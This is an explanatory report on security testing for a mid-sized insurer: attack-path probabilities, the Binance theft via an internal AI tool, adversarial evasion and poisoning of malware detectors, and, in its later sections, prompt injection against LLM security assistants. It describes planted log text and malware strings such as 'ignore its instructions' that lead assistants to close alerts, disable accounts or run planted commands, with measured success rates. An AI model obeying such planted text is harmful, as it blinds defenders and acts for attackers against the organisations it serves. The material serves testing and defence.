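P(path) = P(*A₁*) × P(*A₂* | *A₁*) × P(*A₃* | *A₁* and *A₂*).

The vertical bar means "given that", so the second factor is the chance that step two succeeds when step one has succeeded. This may be very different from step two's overall chance of success.

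Suppose an attacker emails the insurer a program disguised as an invoice. For this type of file, which is easier to catch than harmful attachments in general, the email filter has an invented miss rate of 0.05. The endpoint classifier has one of 0.10. If the two products fail independently, the chance that a file passes both is

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 1 in 200.

Now suppose that both vendors license the same underlying model. A file that fools it in the filter will often fool it on the laptop too, so the classifier might miss 60% of the files that have already passed the filter. The chance becomes

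0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, or 1 in 33,

which is six times as high.

Testing each product separately would not reveal the difference. Of 1,000 such files, the filter misses 50 and the classifier misses 100, whether or not they share a model. Both products miss about 5 of the same files if their failures are independent, and 30 with the shared model. The vendors' miss rates could therefore both be accurate while the insurer's combined protection was much weaker than it would expect from those rates. The team has to run the same files through both products to measure the overlap.

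Repeated attempts widen the gap in absolute terms. If an attacker sends 100 files and each has an independent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is about 39% (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰) in the first case and about 95% (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) with the shared model. But real attempts are rarely independent. A hundred identical copies will mostly pass or fail together, while an attacker who learns from each failure can have a better chance than this calculation would give.

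After a file gets past both products, an employee must still open it, and the intruder must then get from the laptop to an account with access to the customer database. If these two steps have invented probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3, the whole path has a probability of 0.0003 if the products fail independently and 0.0018 with the shared model. When several paths lead to the database, the sum of their probabilities is an upper limit on the chance that at least one succeeds. The true figure may be lower, because more than one path can succeed in the same attack.

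Products with different models can still share a weakness in other software. Foundjem and colleagues traced dependencies across 854 machine-learning code repositories and found dense clusters of vulnerabilities around particular libraries. They name TensorFlow, used for building models, and OpenSSL, used for encryption, among the dependencies behind the most severe vulnerabilities. The insurer's sharing edges should therefore include libraries that products have in common, where a bill of materials lists them. They should also include language-model providers that products have in common, since an outage at one provider could disable two products at once.

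### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly through one of the exchange's own AI tools. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, mentioned only an engineer's compromised laptop, from which the attackers had apparently reached a service container (an isolated package of running software). A longer report on 3 November mentioned the AI tool. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) describes that report in detail.

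The attack began in June, when a wallet engineer ("Engineer A" in the report) clicked on a malicious search advertisement and downloaded a tampered version of Homebrew, a tool for installing software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. By then, however, the attackers had learned what Engineer A did and who the engineer's colleagues were, and changing the credentials could not undo that.

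In September, a supposed project director contacted Engineer B through a recruitment platform. During the interviews that followed, Engineer B downloaded a coding assignment onto a work computer. The assignment contained malware that replaced part of a legitimate development tool and evaded the computer's endpoint security.

On 20 October, the attackers used an internal AI tool, through Engineer B's computer, to compromise the computers of Engineer A and a third employee, Engineer C. On Engineer A's computer they found a token, a stored credential for deploying containers. Nine days later they logged on to Engineer C's computer, used Engineer A's credentials to deploy a container, and ran a script against the service that signs withdrawals from Binance's wallets. Within four minutes, they had taken 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets, and they then took other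 currencies.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November. The FBI attributed the theft to the North Korean group TraderTraitor, and North Korea denied it.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the new element was the victim's AI, not the fact that the attacker had AI. In Segal's view, none of the other steps needed an AI model. Those steps were a poisoned software installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. Segal called the hack the first large incident in which the public record raises the question of what attackers can do with a company's own AI tools.

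Segal seems right that the known steps did not require AI, but the attackers may still have used it. For example, a fake recruiter could have written messages with a language model and left little sign of it. Neither Muncaster nor Constantin explains how the internal tool helped. The attackers may have given it harmful instructions, used access it already had, or exploited an ordinary flaw in its software. Binance later rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that the tool's access was at least part of the problem.

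The path on a graph would look like this:

Engineer B's computer → internal AI tool → Engineer A's computer → deployment token → wallet-signing service.

An edge from the AI tool to Engineer A's computer would have shown that an attacker could reach the wallets by compromising an engineer who used the tool. An ordinary map of Binance's network, without this edge, could have included the token and the signing service and still treated Engineer B's computer as a separate, less serious risk. The edge might be "can act on" or "can influence the input of", depending on how the tool worked, but either would have completed the path.

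This is easier to see in hindsight. A large exchange has thousands of connections, and to find this path beforehand, somebody would have had to record what the tool could reach and then search for paths ending at the signing service. Even without that search, the token deserved attention, because anyone who took over Engineer A's computer by any means could use it. Developers' computers are plausible starting points for an attacker. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Muncaster that they are among the hardest devices to lock down without disrupting work.

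The insurer's nearest equivalent is its security assistant, which can isolate laptops and disable accounts across the company. Six analysts can give it instructions, so an intruder on any analyst's laptop may be able to do the same without an administrator's password. The graph therefore needs an edge from each analyst's laptop to the assistant. The team should also check whether the assistant's account can do more than the assistant's menu offers. If that account can run commands on laptops, an intruder who takes it over could reach every laptop.

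### Where the map goes wrong

Permissions change after the team draws the graph. Suppose an analyst lets the assistant run commands on laptops during a busy night and forgets to remove the permission. The graph still shows that the assistant can only isolate machines, so it omits the most dangerous edge in the company. The team could catch this by exporting permissions from the identity service each month and comparing them with the graph, but possibly weeks late. It should therefore also update the graph immediately whenever the assistant's access changes.

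Vendors can change the graph without touching the insurer's settings. If the email vendor switches to the model the endpoint vendor uses without telling the insurer, a file's chance of passing both products rises from 0.005 to 0.03, using invented figures. Even a contract that requires notice may not help, because the vendor may not know that its own supplier has changed a model. The team therefore has to keep repeating the test that runs the same files through both products.

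The probabilities are guesses until the team tests them, and multiplying them can make the result look more precise than it is. If the team knows only that the classifier misses somewhere between 10% and 100% of the files that pass the filter, a file's chance of passing both is between 0.005 and 0.05. Recording that range is more honest than choosing a number in the middle. Each probability on the graph should have a date and a label, either "guess" or "measured", so that nobody mistakes a guess for a measurement.

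## Testing the models that detect attacks

A vendor's detection rate can't replace the guesses on the insurer's graph, because it may have been measured on ordinary malware, whereas an attacker can keep altering a file until that particular product fails to detect it. The team therefore has to attack its own detection models, and it must first define exactly what counts as a successful attack.

### Evasion, poisoning and extraction

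NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), separates attacks on a model in training from attacks on a finished model. Evasion is of the latter kind. Let *s*(*z*) be the score that a detection model gives a harmful input *z*, let *t* be the alarm threshold, and let *A* be the set of changes the attacker is able to make. If the model catches the original, so that *s*(*z*) ≥ *t*, evasion means finding a change *a* in *A* for which

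*s*(*a*(*z*)) < *t*.

Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker adds or alters up to *k* records in the training data and the maker trains a model *s*′ on the result. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants *s*′(*z*) < *t* for a few chosen harmful inputs. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker wants the same result for any harmful input that carries a particular mark. Availability poisoning makes the model err so often that it becomes useless. Attackers can't always choose the labels on their records. For example, anyone can submit a file to a shared malware-scanning service, but antivirus products then label it harmful or harmless.

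Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because it requires some control over training, but they list real cases. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. Somebody later submitted many near-copies of one ransomware family to the scanning service VirusTotal so that the service would misclassify that family. In both cases the model kept learning from new submissions, as the insurer's claims-fraud model does whenever the insurer retrains it.

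That model is also the easiest to test for poisoning, because the insurer can retrain a copy. The team adds 50 invented false claims, labelled honest, to the copy's training data. It then compares how many other false claims of the same type score below the threshold before and after retraining. Repeating this with 10 and 250 claims gives an idea of how many payments a fraudster would need to obtain before the feedback loop on the graph became a serious problem.

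In model extraction, the attacker sends *q* inputs to a model, records the outputs and trains a copy on them. A sensible measure of success is agreement, the share of relevant inputs that the copy and the original place on the same side of *t*. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that an exact copy is impossible and that even a functionally equivalent one would take too much computation. But a much less faithful copy can be enough, since one that agrees with the email filter on nine files in ten would already let the attacker discard most attempts that would fail.

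### Changes that leave the attack working

The set *A* has to exclude changes that break the attack, because a malware file that scores 0.10 but crashes when opened is not a successful evasion. Much of the difficulty of evading a security product comes from this restriction.

A detection model usually works on features *φ*(*z*), which are numbers calculated from a file *z*, such as its size or how often it calls certain functions. An attacker who knows the model can often calculate which features would lower its score, but must then build a working program that has them, and *φ* generally can't be inverted to calculate a file from its features.

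Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, gave this problem a formal treatment. In their account, the attacker looks for a sequence of transformations *T* that makes the model misclassify *T*(*z*), subject to four constraints:

- *Available transformations*: *T* uses only changes the attacker can make automatically, such as adding code without removing any.
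- *Preserved semantics*: *T*(*z*) behaves like *z* in a set of automated tests, for example by producing the same output.
- *Plausibility*: the altered object looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
- *Robustness to preprocessing*: the change survives steps that involve no machine learning, such as a filter that strips unused code.

Meeting these constraints has side effects. If *x* is the original list of features and *δ* is the change the attacker wants, the altered file ends up with

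*φ*(*T*(*z*)) = *x* + *δ* + *η*,

where *η* stands for everything else that had to change. Adding one function call, for instance, may mean adding the parameters and libraries that the call needs. These extra features can raise or lower the score, and the attacker generally can't work out which in advance.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack using a real file can exist only if there is an attack on the features that respects the limits real files impose. Such a feature attack guarantees a real one only if the attacker also has a working transformation for every permitted change of features. A study that edits only the feature values can therefore report successes that nobody could reproduce in a real file. But these limits alone offer little protection. Using a collection of 170,000 Android apps, the researchers altered malware so that it still worked but evaded both a well-known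 research classifier and a hardened version of it, taking a few minutes per app on average.

Network traffic also limits what an attacker can change. An intruder copying the customer database could send it in smaller pieces to look less conspicuous, but would then need more pieces or more time, and the detector measures both. A phishing page has to look plausible, because it must deceive a person after getting past the filter. In two user studies with 470 participants, a team including Apruzzese, Conti and Wang examined whether altered phishing pages deceive people, which earlier work on such pages had mostly not checked.

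### Running an evasion test

Suppose the insurer wants to test its endpoint classifier. With a security team of six, it would probably hire a specialist, get the vendor's written permission, and keep the malware on machines isolated from its own network.

The tester first decides what the imagined attacker knows. A *white-box* attacker knows everything about the model, while a *black-box* attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) found that research papers use these labels in contradictory ways, and recommends stating what the attacker knows about each component of the system. An attacker who sees the model's score also has an advantage over one who sees only its verdict, because the score shows whether the last change helped.

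The tester also sets a query budget, the number of attempts allowed per file. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A result with no stated budget means little, because almost any model looks strong when the attacker is allowed only three attempts.

The tester next selects 200 recent malware files, from many different families, that the classifier detects unaltered at the threshold the insurer uses. Files the classifier already misses count towards its ordinary miss rate. The tester then alters each selected file, within the budget, until the classifier classifies it as harmless or the attempts run out.

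The tester must then run every file that gets through in an isolated environment to confirm that it still does what the original did. In this invented test, 60 altered files score below the threshold, but 36 of them no longer work, so the success rate is 24 out of 200, or 12%. Without this check, the measured rate would have been 30%.

The tester should measure the share of files that get through, not the share of attempts. If 50 of 100 files get through with up to 500 attempts each, the attacker has succeeded with half of the files, although perhaps only one attempt in 1,000 worked. Rescanning the unaltered files at the end is also worthwhile, because a vendor's cloud service may learn from the tester's submissions and start blocking those specific files. This would make the classifier look harder to evade than an attacker would find it.

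Finally, the report needs a range. For 24 successes in 200 independent trials, a standard 95% interval runs from about 8% to 17%. When there are no successes at all, the upper limit comes from asking how high the true rate *p* could be while still leaving a 5% chance of seeing none:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03.

If a hundred attack attempts in a row fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, an attacker who sends the insurer a thousand different files would succeed with about 30 of them.

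The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the files are independent. If the 100 files come from only ten families, and members of a family always pass or fail together, the tester has effectively run ten trials, and the upper limit rises to about 26%. Neither limit covers attackers with more knowledge, a larger budget or a better method than the tester's.

### The Cylance and Proofpoint cases

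In July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Australian company Skylight Cyber announced that they had used such an attack to bypass CylancePROTECT, a machine-learning endpoint product that companies were using. They had studied how the product extracted features and found that it depended heavily on text inside the file and was strongly biased in favour of one video game. SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution* describes how they added text from the game to malware without changing the malicious code.

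According to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, the bypass worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The larger sample is better evidence, because a method that works only 75% of the time would still succeed on all ten files in about one in 18 such tests.

BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, disputed that the bypass was universal, saying that the technique got past one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. The disagreement is partly about what a test should cover, since another component may still catch a file that fools the model. Spring wrote in a note for CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, that Cylance acknowledged and patched the flaw on 21 July, three days after the announcement. In its post of the same date,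 BlackBerry said only that it had fixed scoring in the cloud and that the new software for customers' machines would follow within days.

The Proofpoint case began with extraction, in which each email was a query and each header an output. The company's email filter wrote its scores into message headers, where recipients could read them. *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), explains that an attacker could collect these scores, build a copy of the model and use it to learn how to write emails that the real filter would score favourably.

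*CVE-2019-20634* (2020), published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the severity as 3.7 out of 10, which counts as low. That seems reasonable for a leaked filter score by itself, but it understates the problem for a customer who relies mainly on the filter to stop phishing. The insurer should check whether outsiders can read its own filter's scores anywhere, including in replies and bounced messages.

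Vassilev and colleagues class both cases as demonstrations by researchers that did not lead to attacks in the wild.

### What recent tests have measured

*EXE-Bench*, by Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026), is the most systematic recent comparison of malware detectors. The researchers trained 30 models on the same collection of about 750,000 Windows programs from 2017 or earlier. Where possible, they set the detection threshold to give a false alarm rate of 1%. They then ran attacks using 5,000 programs, with up to 500 queries for each. The attacks overwrote or inserted anything from a few bytes to several megabytes of content without changing what the program does. The researchers also tested every altered file on all the other detectors.

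Four of the models show how little ordinary accuracy reveals about resistance to attack:

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary test files | Accuracy on files from 2019–2022 | Robustness to altered files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees using features chosen by experts | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| BBDnn, a neural network reading raw bytes | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| MalConv, a neural network reading raw bytes | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
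| ResNet18, a neural network treating the file as a picture | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

All scores run from 0 to 1. Accuracy is the F1 score, which falls when a model misses malware and when it raises false alarms. Robustness is the detection rate for altered files, averaged across alterations of different sizes. A buyer who compared only the first column would see almost no difference between MalConv and the decision trees.

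All four models became much less accurate on newer files even when nobody attacked them (middle column). This also matters to the insurer, because a test result goes out of date even if the vendor changes nothing. These are research models, however, and Ponte and colleagues did not rank commercial products.

A model's results also depend heavily on the attack. *Adversarial Malware Generation in Linux ELF Binaries via Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) summarises earlier experiments. In one, an automated method evaded a decision-tree classifier with 53.84% of files and MalConv with 11.41%, the opposite of the ranking in *EXE-Bench*. Another method, MERLIN, evaded MalConv almost every time. The experiments used different data and settings, but the gap between 11% and nearly 100% is too wide to call MalConv "robust" or "fragile" without naming the attack.

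Results against commercial products vary just as much. The method that got more than half of its files past the decision trees succeeded only 2.31% of the time, on average, against leading antivirus products, whereas MERLIN reached 70% against one commercial antivirus. The insurer can't predict its own product's result from either figure.

The clearest measurement on a system in large-scale use comes from *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025). It describes attacks on Magika, a model that identifies the type of an attached file so that Gmail can send it to a suitable scanner. If Magika misidentifies a document, the file goes to a scanner that isn't designed for documents. The researchers fooled Magika in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes. This figure doesn't measure how often malware would be delivered, though the researchers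 also got samples past the whole pipeline, with Gmail's permission.

Google then deployed the researchers' defence, after which even a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. Part of the improvement comes from secrecy, because the defence assumes that Google can keep some details private, whereas the researchers' original attack used the exact model, which Google had published. The case is a good reason to test a product as a whole. An inventory of only the models that label files "harmful" or "harmless" would have left Magika out.

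Much of the discussion of network detectors is about whether attacks on them are practical. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders can't normally query a company's intrusion detector or see inside it, and that its features depend on one another. Simple changes made without knowledge of the detector are therefore the more likely threat. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) took a similar position, especially for models that keep changing. However, Vassilev and colleagues mention that the security company Palo Alto Networks reported evading a deep-learning detector of traffic between malware and its operators.

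### Whether attackers compute gradients

Much academic research on evasion uses gradients. A gradient measures how quickly the model's score would change if each number in the input changed, and so identifies the small alterations that lower the score most. Calculating it exactly requires the model's internal values or a good copy of the model.

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers rarely compute inputs designed to fool a detection model, because simpler methods usually work and take less time and money. A detection model is also only one part of a larger system. At Facebook, for instance, a spammer has to get past checks for automation, suspicious accounts and unusual activity before reaching the model that judges content, and often can't tell which of them blocked the attempt.

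"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" takes its main evidence from a commercial phishing detector that compares web pages visually. In July 2022 the detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers looked through 4,600 of these, stopping when they had found 100 that seemed designed to evade the detector. These pages used simple tricks, such as blurred logos, cropped images and altered company names, none of which required computing gradients.

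The researchers admit that they can't be sure how a given page was made. They also searched only among pages the detector was unsure about. A page that an attacker had optimised well would have been confidently classified as harmless and never reached the analysts. The sample is therefore good evidence that simple tricks are common, but much weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare.

Documented incidents still mostly fit the argument. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face-recognition checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people in the second half of 2020. According to US prosecutors, a man in New Jersey used wigs to get fake driving licences verified as part of a $2.5 million fraud. The Cylance researchers studied the model closely, but the change they made was crude.

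The Gmail study is the best counterexample, although its attackers were researchers. Nasr and colleagues accept that gradient attacks are seldom the easiest route, but describe a case where they were. Fooling a published model that chooses which scanner to use takes standard techniques and a few bytes, which is much less work than writing malware that a specialised scanner can't recognise. If attackers choose the easiest route, we should expect gradient attacks wherever a valuable system depends on a model that anyone can download.

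AI agents could make it cheaper to evade the models that detect attacks. In a 2021 contest that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, entrants had to alter ten phishing pages so that each would pass seven detectors. Four teams succeeded completely. The winners, a team of two, used 320 queries and finished on day 42. One person working alone used 608 and finished on day 12. The fourth team made 9,982 queries, apparently by automating the work. Skilled labour was the scarce resource, and an agent that writes and runs its own test programs can do some of that work for less money. The head of AI at the security company Sophos said in 2022 that the expensive part was building a tool to produce varied attacks without an obvious signature, which is a programming task of the kind agents do well.

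Attackers who use agents still need access to the model. However long an agent works, it cannot see the internal values of a model that runs only in a vendor's data centre, although it could build a copy from the model's answers. Agents also make simple methods easier to carry out, so attackers may just make more use of methods that already succeed. The laboratory of attacking agents that GAO described fits this pattern, since trial and error against security products does not require gradients.

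The cost argument still holds, but it now seems a weaker reason for companies to give these attacks a low priority. It makes sense for the insurer to test simple changes first, then automated trial and error with up to several hundred queries, and to add gradient attacks for any model that outsiders can download or copy.

### Testing a product whose model is closed

Most of the insurer's detection models belong to vendors, so the contracts determine how much the insurer can test. It should ask for permission to test with altered malware, and for a promise that the vendor will keep the test files out of its training data and block lists until the test ends. It should also ask for the vendor's latest evasion test results, including the attacker's assumed knowledge, the query budget, the detection threshold and the date. The contract should set a deadline for the vendor to fix any evasion the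 insurer reports. With 900 employees, the insurer may not get all of this from a large vendor, but it has the most bargaining power before it signs. A trial period is a good time to run the first test.

A black-box trial needs nothing from the vendor but permission. The insurer can send the same set of altered files every quarter. Suppose the product missed 24 of 200 in March and misses 40 in June, again with invented figures. The team compares the results file by file and finds that the product now catches 5 files it used to miss and misses 21 it used to catch. If the changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 400. The team can reasonably conclude that the product has become worse at catching these files, and ask the vendor what it changed.

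A fixed set of test files gets easier for the product to detect as the vendor encounters similar malware elsewhere. The team therefore also needs some new files for each test, and should report the results for the fixed and new files separately.

The team also runs a second detector, from a different vendor, on the 24 files that evaded the endpoint classifier. It misses 6 of them, or 25%, but with so few files the 95% interval runs from about 12% to 45%. This estimate is still useful for the graph, which previously used a guess for the chance that one product misses what another has missed.

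This figure is probably too favourable, because the tester altered those files to fool only the endpoint classifier. An attacker who knows that the insurer uses both products would look for changes that fool both, so a fair test has to include files altered to fool both. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026) notes that academic work has mostly evaluated single models and that only a few studies have examined malware detectors that combine several.

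## Testing security assistants built on language models

An attacker has to alter a file without breaking it to evade a detection model. The attacker may only need to add a sentence to mislead a security assistant, because the assistant reads the file as text and the sentence doesn't affect how the program runs. The insurer's assistant reads emails, log fields, file names, tickets and malware reports, and attackers can write at least part of each.

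JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* explains that a simple AI scanner pastes a suspect file directly after its instructions, so the model cannot reliably tell where the instructions end. Developers label text by role, such as user or tool, but research discussed in Schneier on Security's *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection* (2026) attributes prompt injection to models confusing these roles.

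Logs are an especially convenient route for attacking a security assistant. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that an attacker chooses the web addresses, browser names and usernames in a request, and the defender's systems record them by design. A single request can therefore carry both an attack and a false explanation of it. Attackers may also have room for long passages of text. *Log poisoning in AI agents* (Kerkhofs, 2026) describes a flaw in the AI assistant OpenClaw that let outsiders write nearly 15 KB into its logs, enough for more than 2,000 words.

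### From a planted log entry to a disabled account

The insurer's graph already shows a path from the login page's username box to the assistant. An attacker guessing a claims handler's password could use that path to plant a message. The message could imitate a note from the head of security and describe the failed logins as an approved test.

The SIEM raises an alert about 40 failed logins, and the assistant's software fetches the records behind it, including the attacker's message claiming that the logins are an approved test. The software combines the operator's instructions, the alert and the records into one text for the model. If the model treats this claim as true, it repeats it in its summary and the assistant closes the alert, so no analyst will be watching the account if the attacker's next password guess is right.

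A different message could get the on-duty analyst's account disabled. The attacker writes that this account, whose username is easy to guess from an email address, is the source of the attack. The model outputs a request to disable it, and the identity service does so because the assistant has that permission. The request looks exactly like one for an account that really is compromised.

The injected message has to survive every step, so the team can test the steps separately. It checks whether the username field keeps a whole sentence, whether the SIEM passes it on, whether the model's output changes, and whether the software carries out the resulting request. *Poisoning the SOC*, a conference poster by Seymour, describes a similar test of a real company's systems, in which the testers catalogued the fields that reach the SIEM intact and then tried an injection in each.

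Short log fields give only partial protection against planted text, because an attacker can split the text across several entries. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, and the split text still worked 76.4% of the time.

### Testing for missed attacks, leaks and harmful actions

An assistant that reads text planted by an attacker can overlook an attack, leak information it has access to, or act for the attacker. The insurer needs a separate test for each of these failures, run on a copy of the assistant whose tools record requests without carrying them out.

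To test for missed attacks, the team runs the logs of known attacks through the assistant twice, once with planted text and once without. The run without it provides a baseline, since assistants miss attacks even when nobody is trying to deceive them. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) measured this in a simulated company of 200 people. Earlier stages of the system had detected 39 attacks. Google's Gemini 4 then closed every remaining alert for 12 of them, and the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite did the same for 17. A team that tested only with planted text would have attributed all of these misses to that text. ALERT-BENCH, the test set in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), could help with the baseline because it gives an agent one alert and has it search a working SIEM for evidence.

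The team also has to read the summaries. In one of Pandey and Bhujang's tests, planted text made the model omit or play down the attack in 96% of summaries, but none explicitly labelled the attack benign. A script that searched for the word "benign" would have reported no successful injections.

To test for leaks, the team puts a decoy record, such as an invented customer, where the assistant can read it. The team then plants text that asks for the record and looks for the customer's name anywhere an outsider might see it, including replies, shared tickets and web addresses that the assistant's tools contact.

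When the assistant requests harmful actions, the team counts those that the planted text asked for separately from any others. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) shows why both counts are needed. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command in 160 trials, but in 31 of them it ran a different command that the test classed as dangerous. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ran dangerous commands in 22 of 50 trials on logs that contained no attack, so a baseline is essential here too.

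### Success rates in experiments

Published success rates range from zero to nearly 100%, and much of the variation comes from the type of text, the task and the model.

Blunt commands to ignore all instructions now mostly fail. Pandey and Bhujang tested OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, on 120 malicious log entries for each combination of attack, task and defence. When the model labelled entries as harmful or harmless, blunt commands never worked. Without defences, false claims of authority led it to label 68% of the entries harmless. For summaries, the most effective text imitated the end of the log followed by an official verdict, which produced the 96% figure.

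Canale likewise found that fixed commands changed one verdict by flash-lite and none by Gemini 4, while believable cover stories worked much better. One successful story presented the attacker's tool as a debugger that engineers had authorised for an urgent repair. Telling a model to treat log fields as data doesn't solve this, because a false explanation can mislead it without containing an instruction.

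Text planted in malware can also mislead the model analysing it. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) took 35 Windows programs that Gemini 2.5 Pro had correctly identified as malicious. To each they added a section that never runs, containing product details and release notes that presented the program as a security tool. Gemini then rated 30 of the 35 benign, whereas direct commands in the same section changed none of its verdicts. The false description worked because it fitted the evidence, as real security tools also record the screen and watch other programs. It fitted a set of 40 Linux malware files less well, and Gemini rated 16 of those benign.

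OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rated none of the 35 Windows programs benign, but GPT rated 25 of them below "malicious" and Claude rated 15 below it. Choi and colleagues chose the programs based on Gemini's original verdicts, so these counts may include programs that GPT or Claude had never rated malicious. Even so, a lower rating could delay an analyst's review of a file.

Shah's experiment most closely resembles the case of the insurer's disabled account. Shah gave eight models simulated access to cloud systems, planted 32 instructions in logs and error reports, and ran five trials of each. Llama ran the planted command in 86.2% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 53.8%, GPT-4o in 52.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8%. The most effective instructions looked like ordinary repair steps and cited invented procedure numbers. Shah's agents could run any command, so the results probably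 overstate the risk for an assistant that can take only two actions.

Two larger tests on logs produced very different attack success rates. Karanjai and colleagues used 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them adversarial, and reported an average of 83.4% across three commercial models. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* reports 16.1% over 2,250 runs on five open models. The models, attacks and definitions of success differed, so the insurer can't use either figure as an estimate for its own assistant.

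### Malware with text for AI scanners

Attackers have also put such text into real malware. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a prototype, found in June 2025, containing text that directed any AI model reading it to ignore its instructions and report no malware. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 continued their analysis despite this text.

The Hacker News (2025) reported on a malicious package that had been downloaded 18,988 times from npm, a public collection of JavaScript software. A sentence in the package told the reader to forget everything it knew and claimed that the code was legitimate. The attacker may not have needed this sentence, because vulnerability databases had flagged one version and developers who installed later versions got no warning, according to Koi Security, which analysed the package.

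In later examples, attackers try to stop the analysis instead of dictating its result. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a program that steals data from Macs and links it to North Korea. The program contains 38 fake system messages about expired credentials, full disks and failed operations, which imitate the format of an AI analysis tool, apparently to make the model stop its analysis. WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker* reports that a Russia-aligned group attacking a Ukrainian target put a request for help building a nuclear weapon in a script's comments, apparently hoping that an AI scanner would refuse to continue before it reached the malicious code. In another case, a package repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times to reach the limit on how much text a model can take in.

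These cases show that attackers expect AI to read their files, but not that the text often works. Conventional detection, such as pattern matching and behavioural rules, still catches a file with such a header, according to an analysis quoted in Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026). The insurer should send every refused, incomplete or failed analysis to an analyst, because a refusal helps the attacker only if the system then lets the file through. Defenders can also use prompt injection against attacking agents, as Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injections for Defense* (2026) discusses.

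### Repeated attempts

An outsider can easily make 100 login attempts, so an attack with a low success rate per attempt can still be likely to succeed. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The chance passes 50% after 35 attempts. No planted command succeeded in 160 trials against Claude Sonnet 4.6, but even that result is statistically compatible with a success rate of up to 2.3%.

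As with malicious files, identical attempts mostly succeed or fail together. When Canale ran flash-lite a second time on the same 169 alerts, it gave the same verdict on every one. Results for different wordings of one cover story can be correlated too. Suppose a cover story has a 10% chance of suiting the insurer's system, and works on 20% of attempts if it does. The average success rate is still 2% per attempt, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is only about 10%, because there is a 90% chance that the story never works.

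An attacker who changes the story after each failure can succeed more often. Canale had a language model write cover stories, see only the verdict and try again. Against flash-lite, it succeeded in 22% of 27 cases on the first attempt and 56% within eight. If every attempt had an independent 22% chance of success, the rate within eight would have been 86%, so in some cases evidently no story worked. Against Gemini 4, it succeeded in 17% of 24 cases on the first attempt, and three more attempts did not raise that rate. The samples are small, and a more capable attacker might have found better stories.

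Someone attacking the insurer may not see the assistant's verdict. They can't tell from outside whether an alert was closed, but they can easily check whether an account was disabled by trying to log in. As with the email filter, an attacker could also practise on a purchased copy of the assistant, so the insurer might see only the successful attempt.

Repeated attempts also increase the attacker's risk of detection, because every failure leaves a strange entry in the logs. If the insurer had an independent 5% chance of noticing each one, the chance of it missing all 100 would be about 0.6%. This protection disappears if only the assistant under attack reads the logs.

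### Measured effects and costs of defences

| Defence | Measured effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Input filtering | Microsoft's filter caught 1 of 32 planted instructions and Google's caught none (Shah) | Can delete evidence that analysts need |
| Separating data from instructions | Benign verdicts on malware fell from 29 to 15 of 35 (Choi and colleagues) | Little, but often only the vendor can do it |
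| Narrow permissions | A check outside the model blocked all 15 unsafe proposals and allowed all 40 legitimate requests (Santos-Grueiro) | The assistant can do less by itself |
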